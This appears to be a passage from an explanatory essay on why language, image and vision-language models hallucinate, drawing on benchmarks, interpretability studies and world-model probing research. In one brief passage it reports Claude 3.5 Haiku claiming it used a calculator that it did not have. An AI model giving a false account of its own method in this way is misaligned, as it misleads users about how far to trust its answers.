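which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect

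0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so it should abstain. At 75% it would break even, and at 90% it could expect 0.6 points. With t = 0 the penalty disappears and guessing becomes the best policy again.

Examiners have long used negative marking for people. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake, because it can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given.

### Two tests of the incentive account

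Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to two OpenAI models. The scores in the fourth row of this table are calculated from their figures.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if a mistake costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right when told always to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

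o4-mini would rank above GPT-5-mini on a leaderboard based on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so its earlier, lower score had come from leaving more questions unanswered, not from being less able to answer them correctly.

GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it originally answered. When told to guess, it answered nearly all the others too, but its total rose by only 5.8 points. If its original answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined.

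This counts against the third premise of the grounding argument, that a system without a connection to the world can't tell a true output from a plausible but false one. GPT-5-mini was answering from memory and could still tell them apart to some extent. A defender could fairly reply that it did so poorly, since more than half of the answers it gave were false.

In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With Gemini 3 Pro, this check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Judged by accuracy, the check made all four models worse. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers tested.

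So accuracy scores do make a careful model look worse. It is harder to establish whether they have made real chatbots hallucinate more, because the experiment compared ways of scoring finished models. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules. Even when the stated rule removed the incentive to guess, the models still guessed too often. With penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Either earlier training had left them with a strong tendency to answer, or they overestimated their chances of being right.

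The incentive account is also limited in scope. The classification bound concerns errors that arise in pretraining, while grading incentives are meant to explain why later training hasn't removed them.

### How a language model comes to answer or decline

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what happens inside one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it produces an answer. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognizable concept, and traced how some features strengthened or suppressed others.

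The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, features that promote a reply such as "I can't answer that" are active. If the question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features respond to the known name and suppress the refusal. When asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model declined. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. This is good evidence that the features help cause the answer rather than merely accompany it.

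This mechanism can fail because a model may recognize a name without having the fact it needs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which reports this work, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model can't recall the title of a paper he wrote, and the model then gives a false title.

If other models work the same way, they should hallucinate more about people who appear only a little in their training data than about people who don't appear at all. Errors would then not increase steadily as facts become rarer. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point on OpenAI's website. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

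It isn't certain that other models work this way. Ferrando and colleagues found comparable features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but both models are old, and tracing methods miss part of what a network computes.

In another case from Anthropic's study, the model's explanation was as unreliable as its answer. When asked to use the cosine of 23,423 in a calculation, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real computation, though their method may have missed one. The model can generate a reassuring account of its method in the same way as it generates a false date, but a user would naturally take the mention of a calculator as a reason to trust the number.

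Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the small computing units that make up the network, are enough to predict reliably when it will hallucinate. That can still be hundreds of neurons in a network with half a million. Intervening on these neurons affected over-compliance, the model's tendency to go along with requests when it shouldn't. This suggests that some hallucinations come from a general pressure to give users what they ask for, rather than from a fault in how the model stores facts.

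The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, which had only been pretrained, so later training didn't create the signal, although it may have strengthened or weakened its effect. This fits the claim that hallucination begins in pretraining and persists partly because of grading. But neurons that predict a false answer don't necessarily cause it, and researchers are still investigating whether dedicated neurons exist, for instance in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026).

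### How often current models guess wrongly

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs a test, introduced in the paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025), of whether models can recall facts and abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer. It reports right and wrong answers separately. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

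Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to those instead of declining. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 80%. Another gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 50%. The second model looks better by this measure but gives five times as many wrong answers.

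Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves refusals unpunished. If the net score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures imply roughly these results:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
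| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a mistake costs three points | 2 | 45 |

Excluding questions that a model skipped or answered only partially, about 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. The choice between them depends on how serious a mistake would be. Claude Fable 5.1 might suit someone who can check every answer, but Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice otherwise.

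More accurate models evidently don't always guess less. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, where third place is 46, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported that on an older version of the test, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

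Results from the leaders alone can't establish the correlation across the 86 models in the current test. They do show that knowledge and restraint don't always go together, though Gemini 4 Carbon has a good deal of both.

They have also changed quickly. Soon after the test appeared in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy. A year later, the best score is 54 on a harder set of questions. An improvement this large would be surprising if frequent guessing were an unavoidable result of training on text.

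### What would "I don't know" look like in a picture?

A diffusion model on its own can't decline to produce a picture. Its steps always end in one, and no arrangement of pixels is reserved to indicate that the model lacks information about, say, what a particular church looks like. It could in principle leave the unknown part blurred, but in most training photographs blur doesn't mark missing information.

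Many people now use image generators through a chatbot, which can reply in words before any drawing starts. These products already decline requests that break their content rules, and the thinking mode of OpenAI's Images 2.0 can search the web. A warning that the system hasn't learned what a particular building looks like is therefore technically possible. The warning would be harder to make reliable if the chatbot and the generator are separate networks. The chatbot's features for known names may activate for a church that appears in many guidebooks, even if the generator was never trained on a picture of it.

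Users could test whether current products give such warnings because they lack knowledge. They could ask for pictures of a hundred obscure churches and a hundred famous ones, let the system answer in words, and count the warnings in each group. The famous churches are needed because a system that attached a warning to every picture would otherwise get a perfect score.

Scoring gives developers little reason to add this. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for example, uses a trained network to turn every picture into a list of numbers, then compares the generated pictures with real ones:

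FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those numbers for real pictures (r) and generated ones (g), and lower scores are better. The formula doesn't measure whether a picture shows its subject correctly. If a generator refused every request for hands, its score would probably get worse, because its pictures as a group would differ more from real photographs. The score was also a poor guide to wrong finger counts in Fu and colleagues' tests.

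People's votes can also miss factual errors. Artificial Analysis uses blind votes between pairs of outputs to rank language models that build interactive 3D scenes, and similar votes can rank image generators. A voter who sees two pictures of an obscure church can compare their light and sharpness but can't tell which tower is right. Voters would presumably prefer either picture to a written refusal.

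Image scoring therefore probably rewards images that look plausible, much as accuracy scores reward plausible guesses in text, though the reward could be stronger or weaker. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of an image generator on votes from two groups, show only one group a photograph of the real subject, and compare how many false details each copy produces.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

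A single output doesn't show how uncertain the model was, but repeated sampling can. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as the real date is in autumn. Each answer looks certain on its own, but the disagreement among them shows that the model had no settled answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this observation into a measure. A program samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

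SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

summed over the groups. It is zero when every answer has the same meaning. Three different birthdays with equal probability give log 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three groups.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can express one fact in many ways, and that variety would look like doubt in a measure based on wording. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For ordinary entropy, the figure was 69%.

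The method targets confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues' term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes them as answers given without enough knowledge to support them. If a model gives the same false answer every time, the entropy is zero and the method doesn't flag the answer. DeepSeek-V3 came close to this when it miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It gave only two different answers, so the entropy couldn't exceed log 2, or 0.69.

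The consistency check in the *Nature* article is a crude, two-sample version of the same method, so it gives some idea of how common stable errors are in more recent models. The published scores imply that the four models still answered between 9% and 20% of the questions wrongly after the check. About a third of the original errors remained for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two-thirds remained for Claude Opus 4.5. More samples might catch some of these, but a method that relies on disagreement can't detect an error when all the answers agree.

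Stable errors may have a different cause from random guesses. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested models on scientists who are easy to confuse and on everyday problems with a tempting shortcut. They conclude that biased inference can cause a hallucination even when the model has the relevant knowledge. A model with a strong bias towards the wrong scientist would presumably choose that scientist repeatedly, so its semantic entropy would be low.

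### Instability while a picture forms

A diffusion model has a related sign, which can be read from a single run. At any step t, the program can estimate the finished picture by removing all the predicted noise at once:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

Early in denoising, many pictures are compatible with the noise, and the model's estimate of the final picture, x̂₀, is a blurred average of them. Later the estimate normally settles on one picture. It keeps changing for longer when the result will lie outside the training distribution, so Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of x̂₀ over a chosen range of steps and discarded the pictures with the highest variance.

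| Training data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points from a grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Triangles, squares and pentagons | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

The abstract's claim that the method removes over 95% of hallucinations and keeps 96% of good samples is based on the first three rows, which are all synthetic data. The method used the last 15 or 20 steps for the clusters, but steps 850 to 700 for the shapes, counting down from 1,000, because the pictures of shapes had usually settled by step 700. Anyone applying the method to a new generator would first have to find a suitable range of steps.

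The result for hands is based on about 130 pictures that the researchers labelled themselves, 40 of them with missing or extra fingers. It is clearly better than chance, but a filter this accurate would also discard many good hands. If 11% of hands had the wrong number of fingers, the rate Fu and colleagues measured for one of their models, the filter would discard 88 bad hands and 169 good ones out of every 1,000. About 3% of the remaining hands would still be bad.

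### Do the two signs have a common cause?

Semantic entropy and trajectory variance both measure instability without requiring evidence from outside the model. Both catch some errors but miss those that the system produces consistently. These similarities don't establish that the two measures detect the same thing.

But they differ in what is unstable. A language model with its probability spread over many birthdays still produces an ordinary date each time, but the date varies. In Aithal and colleagues' work, the bad samples lie between clusters and belong to none of them. The corresponding error in text would be a model that splits its probability between 3 July and 15 June and answers 24 June because it is halfway, and there is no reason to expect a language model to do that. So disagreement about birthdays is consistent with missing facts, while variance in the denoising steps is consistent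 with a badly learned score function.

The closest image counterpart to semantic entropy would compare several pictures of the same subject. A program could generate 20 pictures of the Glenfinnan Viaduct from different noise, count the tracks in each, and calculate the entropy of the counts. It would have to compare specific details like this rather than whole pictures, because the light and weather ought to vary. If the pictures showed one track about as often as two, the measure would flag the subject as uncertain. If they all wrongly showed two, it would miss the error, as semantic entropy misses a false date that a chatbot repeats every time.

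That experiment could support a shared explanation for factual errors in text and images. If the explanation is right, entropy should rise for obscure bridges in pictures as it does for obscure people in text, and fall when developers add photographs of the bridge to the training data. The experiment would not help much to explain six-fingered hands, which can appear in one picture and not in the next for reasons unrelated to a missing fact. For now, the two signs resemble each other, but the evidence that they share a cause is weak.

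## Do text and image models represent anything of the world?

Fluent text and sharp images are poor evidence of what a model has learned, so researchers also look inside the network. The first premise of the grounding argument is that training gives a system only patterns in its data. Every network learns from patterns, so the premise is informative only if it rules something out. It would most naturally rule out an internal state that represents the situation behind the data, such as the position on a game board. The network would work out this state from its input and use it to produce its output.

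### Reading and editing a network's activity

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property from those numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights that the probe learns, and p gives a probability for each possible answer. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

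That isn't enough to show a representation, for two reasons. Some information about the input survives even in a network with random weights, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. The trained network may also carry the information without using it. To check this, they change the activations until the probe's answer changes, then let the network continue and see whether its output follows. Each small change has the form

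x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired one and α sets the size of the step.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to Othello, a game in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Their network was given only lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. After it was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that started with one particular opening move, a quarter of the possible games.

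The best probe, which needed a hidden layer, misread 1.7% of the squares, against about 26% when reading an untrained network. Linear probes misread at least 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a closely related representation of the board that is linear.

Li and colleagues then edited the network's activations to change one disc at a time, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas it would have made 2.68 if it had ignored the edit. When they repeated this with boards that no legal game can reach, the corresponding averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible boards are stronger evidence because the network can't have learned the legal moves for them from any game.

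### Places, dates and depth

That network handled only Othello, which is a very small world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the Earth in Llama 2, a family of general language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probe's R² on new places was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A similar probe predicted when historical figures died, with an R² of 0.84. For places within New York City, R² was only 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a low score there because most of the schools, churches and bridges on their list are obscure.

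The map may come partly from the probe. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country is and still give decent coordinates. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would score 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right place, which the researchers call weak evidence that the model itself has a map.

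They also fixed the activity of one neuron in a smaller model at different values, which changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. They conjecture that such features are part of a fuller model of the world that Llama 2 uses to make predictions.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied an early version of the image model Stable Diffusion, which was trained on flat pictures without depth information. They generated pictures, used other programs to outline the main object and estimate how far away everything was, and trained linear probes to predict both from the model's activations. The overlap between the probe's outline and the other program's averaged 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with at most 0.30 for an untrained network.

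The representation also formed early. A probe could find the main object at the second of 15 denoising steps. In one example, the layout of a hotel room was readable by step 5, although an ordinary depth program couldn't detect it in the unfinished picture until step 11. Chen and colleagues then shifted an object's outline in the activations while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same, and the object moved in the finished picture. The median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures.

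So this generator did more than match pixels to words. But Chen and colleagues had discarded about 10% of their pictures as visually corrupted because the depth program couldn't handle them, so their results can't show whether the representation was missing, faulty or unused when a picture went wrong. Depth is also a coarse property. A network could represent a hand's position and distance without representing the number of fingers, and a picture that wrongly gives the Glenfinnan Viaduct two tracks could still have correct depth.

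The depth signal was stronger in the attention layers than in the convolutional layers. In the convolutional layers, it improved only after the network had shrunk the image enough for a small filter to cover a large part of it. This fits Kamb and Ganguli's account, in which local filters alone fail to coordinate distant parts of a picture.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that some of the usual tests are too easy. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full, a program could choose columns at random and represent nothing about the board. Its move would still be legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

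For a harder test, they turned Manhattan into a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained neural networks like those in language models on routes through it. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three produced valid routes between new pairs of points 96 to 99% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

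Vafa and colleagues then ran two tests that anyone with a map would pass. In the first, two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk model scored 0.50. In the second, routes that reach different intersections should allow different continuations. The shortest-route model recovered 20% of the differences and the random-walk model recovered 100%.

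They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 pairs of points. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a route required them. The map still included streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so a few random slips wouldn't explain the model's map.

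Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, a program replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
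| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The result in the first row is worse than it looks, because a single detour was probably enough to make the model fail nearly every time. The training routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include one, and about a third failed. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa describing this as closing 1% of the streets, but in the paper the 1% is the chance of a detour at each turn.

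### Lost with a good map

The absurd map of Manhattan came from the random-walk model, which coped well with detours until they became very frequent. The other two models failed at a detour rate of 1%, so these results don't show that a model with such a map gets lost at the first detour.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a September preprint, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found a good map there after all. They could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the model's position to a different intersection one turn from the destination, its next move was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections and none when they made no edit.

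They attribute the illegal turns to the model losing track of its location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in far fewer dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at its current location. The signal was especially weak when the model had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map, but only 0.1% of those in training.

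To test this, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed.

The two models trained on shortest routes lack most of the map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. Even these models had an internal compass, a state that tracks the direction of the destination and affects which way they turn. This would be enough for most trips if nothing forced the model off its usual routes.

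Size doesn't explain the difference, since the model with 17.1% has as many parameters as the random-walk model. It was trained on a third as many routes, but their variety probably matters more than their number. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where the network trained on random games did well on their stricter tests and the one trained on championship games did badly. Expert games and shortest routes leave out most of the possible moves and turns, so a network can predict them fairly well by repeating common patterns.

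These worlds have fixed rules and a limited number of states, unlike most of what people ask chatbots about. They still show why we can't tell what a model represents from a wrong answer alone. A model can make an illegal turn because it has no map, or because it has a good map but the wrong position on it.

### A poster that ChatGPT could draw but not describe

Some systems now both write and draw, so researchers can test them on the same subject in both media. In August 2025, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters. ChatGPT often refused to draw posters for copyright reasons, so they asked it to show how each one would look on a white wall. In separate conversations, they asked it to describe the same posters accurately, without mentioning anything that wasn't there. It did both tasks from memory, with no copies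 of the posters and no web search.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared the drawings and descriptions with the real posters and made one checklist per poster to grade both. The researchers ran the grading three times and corrected the checklists by hand. On average, the descriptions failed 45% of the items and the drawings about 6%. The counts below are totals for all nine posters in one of the three rounds.

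| Error | Possible | In descriptions | In drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail left out | 122 | 19 | 3 |
| Detail wrong | 122 | 24 | 3 |
| Something invented | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| All errors | 143 | 63 | 6 |

The description of the poster for *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* had Harry holding a wand, but he is holding a sword. It also included Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, which are plausible because they are in the film, but none of them is on the poster.

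The row for inventions makes the descriptions look worse than they should. For example, "Snape should not be present" became a checklist item only because the grader had already found Snape in one of ChatGPT's answers, so that answer was almost certain to fail it. Without the 21 items in that row, the descriptions fail 43 of 122 items and the drawings fail 6, so the descriptions still fail about seven times as many.

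The experiment's design also favoured the drawings. Aerni and colleagues picked posters that they expected the model to have memorized well, and when ChatGPT offered several drawings, they kept the most accurate. They left out Gemini and Grok models because these couldn't reproduce any of the posters. The experiment therefore shows that one system can be much more accurate in one medium than in another, but not how common such gaps are.

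OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-5 produces images, so the drawings might have come from a partly separate network that had learned more about posters. To rule this out, the researchers used Janus-Pro and Harmon, two open models in which one language model handles both text and images. They trained only this shared part and left the components that encode and decode images unchanged.

First, the researchers taught the models 600 artificial portraits, each with an invented name and its own combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. Given a name, the models drew a face with mostly the right features. In multiple-choice questions about the same features, they were only about a third as accurate, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

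The next experiment used made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. The models drew the right images even for combinations missing from their training, so they weren't just copying whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position about 97% of the time, but scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked what the position words meant.

Harmon is poor at answering questions in general, which could have produced the same result. So the researchers asked it about faces again, replacing each name with a German description of the person's features. It then did clearly better than guessing, although not well, so weak language skills explain only part of its failure.

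### Missing knowledge or failed access?

In the portrait experiment, the information must be somewhere in the shared network, since that was the only part that changed and the drawings were mostly right. The system as a whole contains the knowledge but fails to put it into words.

But its training on the portraits linked names only to pictures, never to phrases such as "green eyes". The network may have learned how to draw the face without learning anything it could use to answer a question in text, much as people can type a familiar password but struggle to recite it. Aerni and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the posters, because web pages are more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of the poster.

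Probing could help to distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could ask Janus-Pro the colour of someone's eyes and try to read the correct colour from its activations while it gives the wrong answer. If a probe finds "green", and strengthening that signal corrects the answer, the model represents the colour but fails to use it. If the colour is readable only while the model draws, the model doesn't represent it when answering in text.

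Another test would be to let the model draw the poster, look at its own drawing and then describe it. Aerni and colleagues tried a weaker version of this, asking ChatGPT to visualize each poster before describing it. The descriptions still had far more errors than the drawings, but ChatGPT couldn't produce a picture as part of its reasoning, so the result doesn't settle the question.

A system may have a real concept of the poster even if it can't use that concept in both media, although a defender of the first premise could argue otherwise. People have similar gaps. Patients with optic aphasia can recognize an object they see but can't name it by sight, and this doesn't mean that they have no concept of it.

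The premise is false for the Othello network and the random-walk model, which both use an internal state that represents a board or a place. It is closest to true for the model trained on shortest routes, which represents direction but little of the map. A weaker premise, that models represent some things well and others badly or not at all, fits all of these results. But it doesn't support a general conclusion about what a model can get right, even for a single subject. For example, ChatGPT left Malfoy out of its drawing of the poster but included him in its description.

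## Do errors disappear when a model receives evidence from the world?

ChatGPT was working from memory when it described Draco Malfoy on a poster that doesn't show him. If missing evidence caused the error, a model given the poster should do better. Many models do receive similar evidence, such as a photograph, scanner readings, or video of what followed each action in a series. They still make errors, and those errors test the grounding argument as long as we specify the sense in which each system is grounded.

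### Seeing a fork that isn't there

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. The image gives the model the most direct kind of evidential grounding, since it shows what the question is about. Training on captioned pictures also provides a little sensorimotor grounding. These models still sometimes report things that aren't in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. GPT-4V did this with the refrigerator in Julia Child's kitchen.

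*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied object hallucination in five open models using POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains some object. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside things in the picture. A typical question would ask whether there is a fork in a picture that shows a plate but no fork.

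Part of their method also tests the grounding argument. When they added enough random noise to a model's encoding of the picture to destroy the information in it, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. With the picture intact, the five models answered 84.8 to 88.5% of questions correctly, so the visual evidence removed roughly three-quarters of the errors. Heavy noise isn't quite the same as having no picture, but the effect is large enough to leave little doubt that the models use the picture.

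The remaining errors are fairly common. In the test set, the models wrongly answered "yes" to between 5.0% and 18.4% of the questions about absent objects. In a separate set of 1,000 questions, the rates were between 12.6% and 15.9%. These figures are rough, since one model, LLaVA-v1.6, had a rate of 5.0% in the test set and 13.4% in the other. All five models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and their error rates may be a poor guide to those of the leading chatbots.

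### How expectations override a picture

A vision-language model typically combines an image encoder, which turns the picture into tokens, with a language model that processes those tokens along with the question. The language model has usually learned from a huge amount of text before it receives any pictures, so it already has strong associations between things that often appear together in text.

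Suppose those expectations make a fork beside the plate nine times as likely as no fork, while the tokens from the picture favour "no fork" by four to one. Combining the two by the rules of probability gives odds of

9 × 1/4 = 2.25

in favour of a fork, or a probability of 69%. The model answers "yes" even though the picture pointed the right way. If the picture had favoured "no fork" by twenty to one, the probability would have been 31% and the answer "no". A network doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly to behave in much the same way. Nor is it a mistake to use expectations, which help whenever forks do lie beside plates. The hardest POPE questions pick out the cases in which they mislead.

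Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on others, offers one route for this to happen. In every layer, each part of the mechanism (a head) divides a fixed total among the tokens. If S_v is the share that goes to the picture and S_t the share that goes to the text, then

S_v + S_t = 1

and anything the text gains, the picture loses. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, summarize earlier work which found that the early layers concentrate on the picture and the later ones shift towards the text. An error can therefore arise early, if attention spreads too thinly over the picture to pick up the detail that matters, or late, if the model loses hold of what it has already established.

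They inspected 200 hallucinations by hand and attributed about 16% to the early problem, 20% to the late one and 10% to both together. Even if these groups don't overlap, they cover fewer than half of the cases. Strengthening the heads involved raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points across three models and five benchmarks. This gain is useful, but it suggests the division of attention is only part of the explanation.

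### Turning down the hallucination pathway

Liu and colleagues looked for the parts of each network that push it towards a false "yes". They ran every question with the picture intact and again with the picture buried in noise. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one component of the network to its value from the intact run. The effect of a component is

IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt

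where Δ is the network's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. Some components had a larger effect on questions that the model answered correctly, and Liu and colleagues call these the visual grounding pathway. Others had a larger effect on questions where it hallucinated, and these form the hallucination pathway. All five models had both, although the models differ in how they feed the picture to the language model.

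To test whether the hallucination pathway matters, the researchers multiplied the output of its components by 0.25 or 0.5 while the model answered new questions. For LLaVA, whose pathway is spread across 30 components, they scaled down only the ten strongest. False "yes" answers fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy dropped by no more than two percentage points.

That result looks less impressive because accuracy didn't rise. If a model stops inventing objects and nothing else changes, it should get more questions right. None of the five models did, so each must have missed more objects that were there, which is the only other kind of mistake. To calculate the last column below, we assume that half of the questions concern absent objects, as in the set that the researchers used for tuning.

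| Model | False "yes" | Accuracy | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15% → 22% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12% → 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 8% → 22% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 9% → 15% |

Llama-3.2-Vision had the largest drop in hallucinations, but it also missed about twice as many real objects as before. The intervention seems to have made the models less likely to answer "yes" rather than better at using the picture.

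However, the effect wasn't a blanket preference for "no". Turning down the same number of randomly chosen components didn't reduce hallucination in any of the three models where the researchers tried it. On another benchmark, AMBER, the intervention reduced false claims about relations between objects by 36 to 47% in three models. It made little or no difference to false claims about attributes, such as colour, in three of the five models. Liu and colleagues suggest that false relations come mainly from expectations about which things occur together, while false attributes may come from imprecise vision. The right answer to all their AMBER questions was "no", so that test couldn't show whether the models also rejected more true claims.

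In the grounding pathway, 61 to 83% of the effects they measured favoured the right answer when a model answered correctly, but only 21 to 33% did when it hallucinated. They draw a stronger conclusion from this difference, that when a model hallucinates, the components that normally carry visual evidence have come to support the wrong answer, and the evidence itself isn't missing or weak.

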